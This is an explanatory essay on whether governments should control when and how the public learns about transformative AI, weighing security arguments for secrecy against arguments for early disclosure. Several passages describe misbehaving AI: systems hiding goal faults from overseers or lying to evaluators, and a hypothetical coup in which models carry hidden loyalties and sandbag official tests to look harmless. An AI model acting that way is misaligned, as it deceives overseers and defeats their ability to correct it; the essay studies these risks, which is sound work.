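# Government control over what the public learns about transformative AI, and when

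## What a government can withhold, delay and say

A government that expects a very powerful AI system may want to decide when the public learns about it, who uses it first and how officials describe it. Governments made the same decisions about nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft, but they had paid for those projects and knew about them from the start. Private companies, most of them in the United States, build the strongest AI systems and are the first to know what those systems can do.

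Suppose an AI company finds that its newest system can do most of the company's own research, including proposing hypotheses, writing the code for experiments and running them. The chief executive privately tells a few officials. Who is told next, and who decides that? *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government would cope with a version of this case. In its scenario, the previous generation of AI had already made the company's research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggested that the new system would make it ten times faster. The company's evaluators doubted that they would notice if the system lied to them. Some employees thought the government ought to know but didn't know whom to contact.

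The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts in its essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the company's leadership and a few people from the executive branch will probably make the decisions. It expects a few dozen employees to check whether the system is trustworthy, and the White House to bring in few outside experts because each of them might leak. In June 2026, however, companies did not know whom in government to brief, what technical information to hand over or how far ahead of a launch to do it, according to Mint's *US grows anxious over AI, orders Sam Altman to delay GPT 5.6*, which draws on a Bloomberg report.

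### How near such a system is

A transformative AI system is one able to change the economy or the balance of power between states on the scale of an industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* applied it to AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be broad enough to include systems that lack many human abilities. Two related terms are narrower. AI Futures Project uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. A petition against building superintelligence, cited in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, defines it as AI that significantly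 outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

The definition of transformative AI has never been precise. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, conceded that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raised the objection that nobody has made clear what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. This makes a disclosure rule hard to write. An industrial revolution shows up in the economy years after the invention, but officials would have to decide while the system was still inside one company. A workable rule therefore needs a stand-in that can be measured early, such as skill at breaking into computers or the share of research the system does by itself.

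By that second measure, nobody outside the companies has seen a transformative system yet. People still chose the research goals and checked the results in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks going through internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) as the cause and attributed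 most of the speed-up to AI itself, but said that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Forecasters revised their timelines at once. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a survey of these reactions, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks that some people are overreacting.

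All of these numbers warrant caution. Less than a year earlier, the same forecasting group had moved its dates the other way, to 2034 for superintelligence, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported. A few days after METR's assessment, OpenAI published data on a similar metric that showed only a small increase in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI finishing much shorter tasks than the forecasts project, and that the gap grew between June and October. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a right answer, while real research is messy. METR's finding concerns "well specified tasks", so both sides could be right about what they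 measured.

Informed people disagree about whether a system like the one in the opening case is a year away or much further off, partly because of secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because, he says, the company has not released data as detailed and high-quality as OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the disagreement would remain if both sides could read the same documents.

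### What there is to keep secret

A developer or a government can keep at least six things about an AI system secret: that it exists, what it can do, how the developer made it, its weights, its test results, and the rules for testing it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Any of the six can become public while others stay hidden. Most of the examples come from one company in one year.

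Anthropic let METR reveal the existence of three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. The public knows them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which are not the company's internal codenames. The public also learned that employees who used the strongest internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to informal polls and interviews. This is weak evidence, but it gives the public some information about the capability of a model that no outsider can try.

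Anthropic kept secret how it achieved the speed-up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted: the information was commercially sensitive, and it might show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic also withheld the weights of its Fable 5 model, which it had made available to hundreds of millions of people, by its own count. Lifland and colleagues treat methods and weights separately when they discuss theft. They think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher, but only "maybe" the weights.

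Disclosing only part of a set of test results can mislead the public. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and kept a fuller version private. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both, along with other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". People who read only the public version could not have noticed the understatement.

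The rules of METR's review, on the other hand, were public even where the evidence was not. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The US government chose the reverse arrangement in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The order is public, but the threshold of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model", and so brings it under the order, is classified. (A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time.)

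The six kinds of information are useful to different people. A rival or a thief wants the weights and the recipe. Voters and legislators can do little with those, but they need to know that the system exists, what it can do, who tested it and under what rules. Much of the argument about secrecy is over whether a government can actually withhold the weights and the recipe while releasing the rest.

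### Disclosure and release

Disclosure means telling people outside the developer and the government that a system exists, what it can do or how it works. Release means letting people outside the developer use it, which can happen in stages.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and named its three versions in June 2026. At the government's request, it let only a small group of vetted partners use the model, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported. Mint put the number of partners at around 20. The public could read about the model and debate the delay, though almost nobody could try it.

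By contrast, Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were already in use when the government ordered the company, in the same month, to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both off for all users, and two weeks later it had permission to restore access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted" US organisations. It could withdraw the models because it held the weights. Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. An announcement is also irreversible, which may lead a cautious official to delay disclosure as well as release. Outsiders can still object while a release is delayed, but only if disclosure has told them there is something to object to.

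### The means a government has

A government can use at least six tools to influence what the public learns and when:

- Classification marks information as secret and lets the state punish people who pass it on, though how far it reaches into a private company's own work is a legal question.
- An order compels the company, as the Commerce Department's export-control order compelled Anthropic.
- An informal request has no legal force and works because the company would rather stay on good terms.
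- Early access lets officials examine or use a system before others do, and Executive Order 14409 invites developers to grant it voluntarily for up to 30 days before release.
- A contract lets the government, as a paying customer, write limits on what the supplier may say.
- Its own announcements let the government choose the moment, the name and the description under which the public first meets a system.

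Formal orders and informal requests leave very different records. An order has a text and a legal basis that a company can contest. The request to limit GPT-5.6 reached the public through an anonymous source and a staff memo before OpenAI confirmed it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the companies were confused about which agency was in charge, since the White House had made the request and the Commerce Department had issued the order. In the staff memo, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was approving access "customer by customer". An informal request can therefore give officials a say over individual buyers, which is more control than many formal orders would give them.

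### When the developer is a private company

A government can use these tools only if it knows there is something to control. The American government knew about the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the atomic bomb, because it ran the project. AI Futures Project points out that the project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, and failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. An AI developer can know about a new capability before its government does, as well as before the public. AI Futures Project guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement, but offers no data for the figure. Officials might learn of the capability at any point in that period.

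Wasil and colleagues want the government to stop relying on volunteered information. They propose regular interviews with employees at the leading companies, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, and auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In November 2026, the companies still decided what access to give outside reviewers such as METR, according to Mother Jones.

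The developer also has its own interest in when the public learns about its progress. AI Futures Project expects leaders to keep quiet because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. McCandlish's reasons for the redactions include a similar concern about competitors, which he also presents as a safety concern because the risks grow if others speed up. A developer can also benefit from publicity. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the month METR's assessment appeared, which gave it a reason to want to look fast but not dangerous.

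A developer that hides a system from the public may still want the president to know about it. AI Futures Project reasons that if an employee speaks out and nobody has briefed the president, he may shut the project down, whereas a president who has known from the start is more likely to see the employee as a traitor. This is speculation about motives, but in the situation it describes, the company and the government both prefer silence and neither has a reason to check the other. Their interests can also clash, as they did over GPT-5.6. Altman said that extensive safety testing was a reasonable idea but that he disliked the government choosing his customers.

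### Three positions

People who favour government control think officials should decide when and how the public learns of a transformative system, because a premature announcement could arm enemies or start a panic. Those who favour early disclosure think the public should learn of the system and its capabilities soon after the developer does, because the decisions that follow are too large for a few dozen people to make. A third group accepts temporary secrecy for dangerous details such as weights, provided that independent outsiders can inspect what is hidden and the rules for hiding it are public.

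Writers on this subject disagree about six questions. The first is whether a government may legally stop a private developer from publishing at all. The second is how long a technical secret lasts once several rivals are working on the same problem, since a secret that lasts a few months gives little advantage. The third is whether secrecy calms an international race or makes each side assume the worst, and the fourth is whether delaying a release protects anyone or only postpones the harm. The fifth is how far the public can rely on a government's own account of a new technology. The sixth is whether anyone can hold a secret review to account when only the reviewers, the company and the officials have seen the evidence.

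## The case for government control of disclosure

Most of the published case for government control comes from Americans who fear that China will get transformative AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its first recommendation. In the third main document, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang treat advanced AI as a problem of deterrence, like nuclear weapons.

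These authors write mainly about espionage, budgets and sabotage, and only in passing about what the public should hear. The case for controlling disclosure therefore has to come from what they say on those other subjects. It consists of five arguments about security and one about democracy.

### What an announcement tells a rival

A published result saves competitors the work of finding it themselves. Aschenbrenner illustrates this with a story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, because he feared the Nazis would build a bomb first. Most of them rebuffed him, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work as a moderator, the material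 that slows neutrons down so that a chain reaction can continue. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he did not publish. A few months later Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no American figure to check his against, so they turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project.

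The equivalent in AI is what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer get more out of the same computing power. In 2024 he estimated that such methods made training about three times as efficient every year. Keeping its advances secret could help a country as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. American export controls on chips, by comparison, perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. He also expected developers to run out of text to train on, which would leave a rival without the newest methods unable to make progress, however many chips it had.

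A rival learns much less from a bare announcement than it would have learned from Fermi's figure. It learns that the goal is reachable, and perhaps by what general approach, which may persuade its government to fund an attempt. But that matters only if the government was in doubt. Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission, told Axios (2025) that he had advised his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. If officials in Beijing assume the same about the United States, they learn little from an announcement.

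Withholding a method does more, as long as the rival is not about to find it independently. On this account, Fermi's silence mattered because Bothe had made an error and nobody in Germany corrected it. The argument for AI therefore depends on how long several well-funded teams would take to find a method they are all looking for.

### Theft of the system itself

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole system without having to understand it. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. He worries most that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the system begins to speed up research. China could then run its own copies at once, and the United States would lose its lead.

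He values the lead largely for the time it gives. A country one or two years ahead could spend six extra months making sure its system was under control. He thinks a lead of one or two months would leave no room to get safety right. Wasil and colleagues add that a theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond to an emergency, so they want protections in place before sufficiently capable systems exist.

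Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can prevent such a theft on their own. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, rated itself at level 0 on its own security scale in 2024. By his reading of the scale, a company would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights from a private company if it made doing so its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would bring the probability below 10%.

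The government can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks and draw on the experience of the National Security Agency (NSA). Aschenbrenner would have researchers work in rooms built for classified material and cut the data centres off from outside networks. He concedes that this would slow the labs, and that a company that accepted a 10% slowdown on its own would suffer for it. But he argues that the country is better off doing research at 90% of full speed and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and having every advance stolen.

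Other writers are more pessimistic about how much is left to protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, considers it likely that foreign powers, including China, have already penetrated the labs. It warns that a national project built with today's supply chain could end up with Chinese trojan horses in its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a spy could follow the AI work at most companies by exploiting a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

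A company could tighten its security and still tell the public what it has built. But thieves can learn from a public account which company to target, and may find technical detail in it that they would otherwise have to steal. This justifies government control only if officials are better than companies at keeping secrets. Aschenbrenner admits that officials' record is imperfect, and his list of successful state hacks includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. The information must also still be secret. If foreign intelligence services have already infiltrated the labs, officials who withhold information may keep it from the public but not from those services.

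### Time for defenders

A model that can find flaws in software is useful both to the people who repair the software and to those who attack it. If the repairers get the model first, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model only to about 50 vetted partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown flaws for these partners, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 in a single version of Firefox.

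The administration adopted the same reasoning. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* describes the White House's strategy after Mythos as an attempt to give American companies and agencies time to repair as much software as possible before adversaries had a comparable tool. Officials reportedly abandoned this approach in June and abruptly restricted Anthropic's models because they discovered that unauthorised people had got into restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards in public ones.

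Hendrycks and colleagues propose a general rule that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. Browsers are easier to defend because their makers update them often. Power and water systems are harder, because operators may be unable to shut them down for repairs, or the supplier may have gone out of business. Their software can go unrepaired for years or decades, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Biological attacks are harder still to defend against, because an engineered virus would keep copying itself while researchers looked for a treatment.

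This rule also shows the limits of a short delay. A thirty-day delay may protect browser users, but it does almost nothing for a water plant that will take ten years to install the repair. For the water plant, the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues leads to lasting restrictions on who may use the model. The writer in Homeland Security Newswire shares the concern for defenders but favors nearly the opposite policy, which is to give the tools to as many defenders as possible even if some attackers get them too.

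The argument concerns release much more than disclosure. The public knew about Mythos while only the partners could use it. Secrecy is needed only for individual flaws, until someone fixes them. Even a delayed release helps only if the chosen defenders use the time well and attackers need longer than the delay to catch up.

### Provoking a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a government has two reasons to stop a rival it sees approaching superintelligence. The rival may dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. The threatened government might begin with espionage and then secretly sabotage the model's training. After that, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, or in the extreme case bomb the data centres themselves.

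"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it already exists. As precedents, it cites Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

An official could conclude that announcing a capability is dangerous because it might start a race or invite an attack. News of a capability can help people in another country who want to counter it. When Axios asked about recent advances by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, called the timing of the disclosure "really quite helpful", since the US administration was considering tighter export controls.

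The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in a public report that any Chinese official could read. All 12 members approved the report. The two measures it spelled out were multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top defence-priority rating for the goods they need. Neither concerns secrecy. When Kuiken explained the comparison with the Manhattan Project, he described a government hiring industry to reach a goal, and he wanted the United States to get there first.

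Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would not wait for such a programme to succeed. Satellites would easily find the facility, and a rival would move to disable it before it could deliver a monopoly on power. Yet they don't conclude that the United States should hide its projects better. They think a state can expect sabotage as soon as any rival *believes* its project poses an unacceptable risk, and that rumours can be enough to create that belief. They want governments to say in advance what they would respond to and how, and to let each other see enough of their data centres to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service.

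Anyone who defends silence on the grounds that disclosure could provoke a rival must assume that the rival would remain ignorant without an announcement, and that it would react worse to an official announcement than to fragments collected by its spies.

### Panic and market disorder

Few of these writers firmly defend the argument that government should control disclosure to prevent panic. Aschenbrenner doesn't use it in his case for locking down the labs, and the Commission's recommendation doesn't mention it. The argument would be that people who learn overnight that a machine can do most office work may sell their shares, stop spending or demand an immediate shutdown before anyone has established what the system can really do. Markets react within minutes, whereas a government needs months to prepare help for people who lose their jobs. On this view, officials should choose the date of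 disclosure and have their plans ready by then.

The American public would already be anxious when it heard the news. In polling reported by CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, a majority of Americans expected AI to take away jobs, and nearly two-thirds thought that government policy would probably fail to ensure its appropriate use. Aschenbrenner recalls how abruptly the country changed course in early 2020. The mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the whole country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. He uses the story to show that Washington responds late and crudely, but on an enormous scale once a threat is close enough, and he expects the same with AI. A supporter of managed disclosure could use the 2020 example as a warning against sudden news, though an opponent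 could reply that the news was sudden because people had ignored the early signs.

The case for delay depends on the assumption that people would take the news better after a period of secrecy than if they heard it in stages from the start. This assumption can be tested against evidence of how people behave when governments tell them about a new danger. The case also depends on officials using the delay to prepare. A longer delay does more harm to markets, because people who know the secret have more time to trade on it.

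### Elected officials or company executives

If the government doesn't decide when the public learns about transformative AI, the developer's executives will, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of this democratic argument for control in "IV. The Project", a later chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in existence, and that democracies decided long ago that elected governments should command the military. He asks his readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. A private developer of superintelligence might even have the power to overthrow the government. He adds that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state, while the special governance structures of AI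 labs collapsed the first time they were tested.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through what he calls "The Project". A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, perhaps under a joint venture that worked with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and so far it has held up poorly. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions as of May 2026, found that most of his technical predictions were on course, but that the labs had not merged, Congress had not voted the trillions he expected and export controls had loosened. Some of his deadlines are in 2028 or later.

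Kuiken holds a simpler version of the democratic argument. When Axios asked him about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI, he answered that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", though he added that there were risks to confront along the way. His answer is a reason to prefer one government to another, but it offers very little evidence about whether either could control AGI.

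Democratic control also requires someone outside the executive branch to know what officials are doing. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that the government probably shouldn't repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which left even the vice president uninformed. He suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. His argument therefore supports legislators' claim to be informed as well as the government's authority over the companies. It justifies withholding information from the public only if those legislators can judge the decisions on the public's behalf.

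### The reasons officials gave in 2026

American officials have put parts of this position into practice with very little public argument. President Trump wrote in Executive Order 14409, quoted in R&D World, that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises "new national security considerations". About a week after he signed it, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman said Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to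 gain more say over testing.

By August the administration had finished the testing framework that the order called for. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration classified the benchmarks and thresholds and declined to publish the framework itself, which is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News in September, and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

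The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but Cairncross's office still refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 1 October, Cairncross publicly warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry to counter China (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*).

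Outsiders have explained the secrecy better than officials have. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the arrangement but gives a sensible reason for part of it: an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can detect. A Semafor columnist thinks the review is really meant to give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, and that the government would want to keep such work private anyway. Another critic, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses).

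Hickok's explanation works for the test questions but is much less convincing for a framework that officials chose not to classify. De Mooy points out that the United States has for decades published the thresholds in its export-control rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

### Secret methods and visible capabilities

Aschenbrenner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that the weights of the most dangerous models must be kept secret. He worries most about theft by the Chinese state, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about terrorists and small rogue states, because they expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers.

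They disagree more sharply about what a rival government should know. Aschenbrenner believes the United States can stay well ahead if it protects its methods. It could then use that lead to make the system safe and to offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to disable the American project long before that point, so they would rather let the rival see that nobody is attempting a takeover. Aschenbrenner's offer would also require the United States to tell other governments roughly what it had, but only once it was safely ahead.

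Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a way to show a rival what a project is for without revealing how it works, though they call the idea speculative. An AI system installed in a data centre would read the code and commands there and report only whether the operators were building a destabilising model. Human inspectors could not do this as easily, since they might remember or leak what they saw. The report would reassure a rival government, but the public would learn the result only if one of the governments published it.

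## The case for telling the public early

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. Like Aschenbrenner, he expected AGI within a few years, and he feared publicity would start a race that the least careful or most aggressive developer would win. In his 2025 AI Futures Project essay on secret training, he explains why he changed his mind. He now wants the public to know what the strongest systems can do while those systems are still inside the company, and he wants outside scientists to be able to study them. He would still keep the weights away from terrorists.

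### Why he expects secrecy by default

Kokotajlo expects companies to hide new capabilities for longer than the three to nine months he thinks is typical now. Companies are tightening their security and separating their teams, so fewer employees know what the newest model can do. A company whose AI does much of the research also needs fewer people than earlier secret projects like Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. Meanwhile, the hidden system helps build its successor, so by the time the public hears about one system, the company may be using a far stronger one.

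He admits that this forecast fails if AGI is hard to conceal, for instance because it has to learn from millions of conversations with customers. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR revealed the existence of Anthropic's three internal models within about four months of the end of their training, but Anthropic had allowed the disclosure, and another company could have refused.

### How a small group misses a fault

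Some faults in an AI system's goals lead it to stop people from noticing and correcting them. Kokotajlo thinks developers can tolerate many faults that the system doesn't hide, but a single hidden one could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers and they have trusted it with wide access. He expects hurried, mostly automated development to produce at least a few hidden faults.

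He compares this with rocketry. SpaceX's engineers had well-understood physics and detailed simulations, but their Starship rockets still kept exploding. They worked out what was wrong with the simulations and launched again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a training process will produce, and can't yet measure those goals reliably afterwards. If a fault is hidden, they also have no visible failure to investigate.

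The few people in charge would have to settle questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether the system should ever lie for the greater good and whom it should obey if the company and the government disagree. They would also have to decide whether the company should pay for a slow redesign that would let people read the system's thoughts, even though the present version seems to behave well. The people who approved the present version have a motive to think it is fine. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the system and its safety case, the developer's written argument that the system isn't dangerous.

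He concludes that secrecy will most likely produce a misaligned system that its makers believe is safe, but this is a guess. He gives probabilities for the possible outcomes in a footnote, but they add up to only 95% and their labels don't match his own list.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a METR researcher describes running a review of the risk that companies could lose control of their AI. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss everything the companies had supplied. The reviewers also had to show in advance why each fact they wanted to publish mattered to the risk, which ruled out open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. When the reviewers could talk to more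 of their peers, "a whole host of new considerations" came up. The researcher doesn't report whether any of these changed the verdict, but the small group had missed things that others noticed, even though its members were specialists with no product to defend.

### What secrecy does to an institution

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) made a more general case against secret research in his essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He took the title from Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. Teller (1987) words the remark differently in *Secrecy in Science*, but the meaning is the same. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that adversaries also benefit from openness, but argued that an open society benefits more.

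His main reason is that secrecy makes some mistakes harder to correct. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people protect a "cherished" error for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack such errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight that the more powerful side wins, though both sides talk in scientific jargon. Secrecy also hurts new ideas, because an inventor usually has to win support outside a hierarchy before its leaders will listen. An AI company's leaders would have a cherished error if they had staked the company on a safety technique that didn't work.

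Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts institutions gradually. Officials see colleagues use it to hide waste or defeat a rival agency, notice that nobody punishes them, and do the same. President Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz read that list as a guide to what people use secrecy for. The ban depends on enforcement, which gets harder as the abuse becomes normal. The habit takes time to spread, so a new organisation can keep secrets during an emergency and still work well for a while, which is how Kantrowitz explained the success of secret research in the Second World War.

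Some of these claims are historical. During the industrial revolution, technology developed fastest in western Europe and America, which he considered the most open societies of their time, though this is only a correlation. Secret bureaucracies have also badly overestimated the security of their own codes. According to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, his example was Germany, which in both world wars kept using codes that the British had broken.

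Other claims are conjecture. Kantrowitz was "convinced" that the war would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with a mature secrecy system and the corruption that comes with one. The country had no such system. Congress and the executive branch openly debated most foreign affairs until the war began, according to the CIA's *Openness and Secrecy*. But nobody can test how the war would have gone with such a system. Kantrowitz also did not measure any agency's decline over decades of secrecy. He told Reason that he still had to study the history of secrecy and expected it to contain many scandals like Iran-Contra.

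He worried about work that neither the public nor the market could test. Companies often develop products in secret without obvious decay, which seems to count against him, but he would probably answer that customers expose a bad product when it goes on sale. Neither the public nor the market can test a model that a company uses only for its own research.

His argument about corruption is weak for a two-year race, because he conceded that secrecy can work in the short run. A supporter of Aschenbrenner's project could cite him in its favour. His argument about cherished errors depends less on time, since leaders can protect a mistake in the first month.

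### Power in a few hands

Even if the secret project builds a system that does exactly what its makers tell it to do, Kokotajlo worries that they could tell it to help them take over the government. They might also start smaller, for example by asking the system how to avoid a trial they feared for their earlier recklessness. Kokotajlo used to think it was enough for good people to build AGI first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position.

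Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how a seizure of power could happen. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. Replacing them with AI systems loyal to one leader would remove this check. A company executive could also train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later bought. A small group could also keep the best tools for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to itself.

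Forethought illustrates this with a hypothetical government project whose head replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. The army buys drones and tanks that run on those models, and he uses them to surround the White House. He succeeds because outsiders don't know what his systems can do and no human colleagues are left to warn them. He could also have told a model to do badly on official tests to make it look harmless.

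In April 2025, when Forethought published this work, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Forethought wants companies to report those capabilities, the instructions they train their models to follow, and who uses the models, for what purposes, and with how much computing power. Other companies, legislators and courts could then react before anyone had used a dangerous capability. Ideally all of this would be public, but where publication would create a security risk, Forethought would show the details to many people with different interests, including legislators from every major party.

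Forethought acknowledges that the scenario requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025. Developers at that time could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and easy to find.

The public could also know about a powerful system and still be unable to restrain its owner. One commenter on AI Futures Project's essay predicted that if developers went public and tried to let humanity decide what the system should do, either the US government would take control or the process would work so badly that its results would be nearly random. Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. He claims only that a seizure of power becomes less likely when more people know what is going on.

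### The argument from consent

People who bear a risk of this size have a claim to know about it and to influence it, even if the developers are competent and honest. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she would expect the world to reject even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation in exchange for getting AI's benefits sooner, though she had no poll to prove it. If she is right, a developer who hides such a risk can take it only because the people who would object don't know about it.

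No developer can get individual consent from eight billion people for a risk that none of them can opt out of, but people can be informed and have a say through elections, courts and public pressure. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, calls openness in government a prerequisite for democratic self-rule. Voters can't support a candidate who wants to limit an AI system if they have never heard of the system. An official might answer that voters have already delegated decisions about national security, including the use of nuclear weapons, but voters know that those weapons exist and can support a candidate who wants fewer of them.

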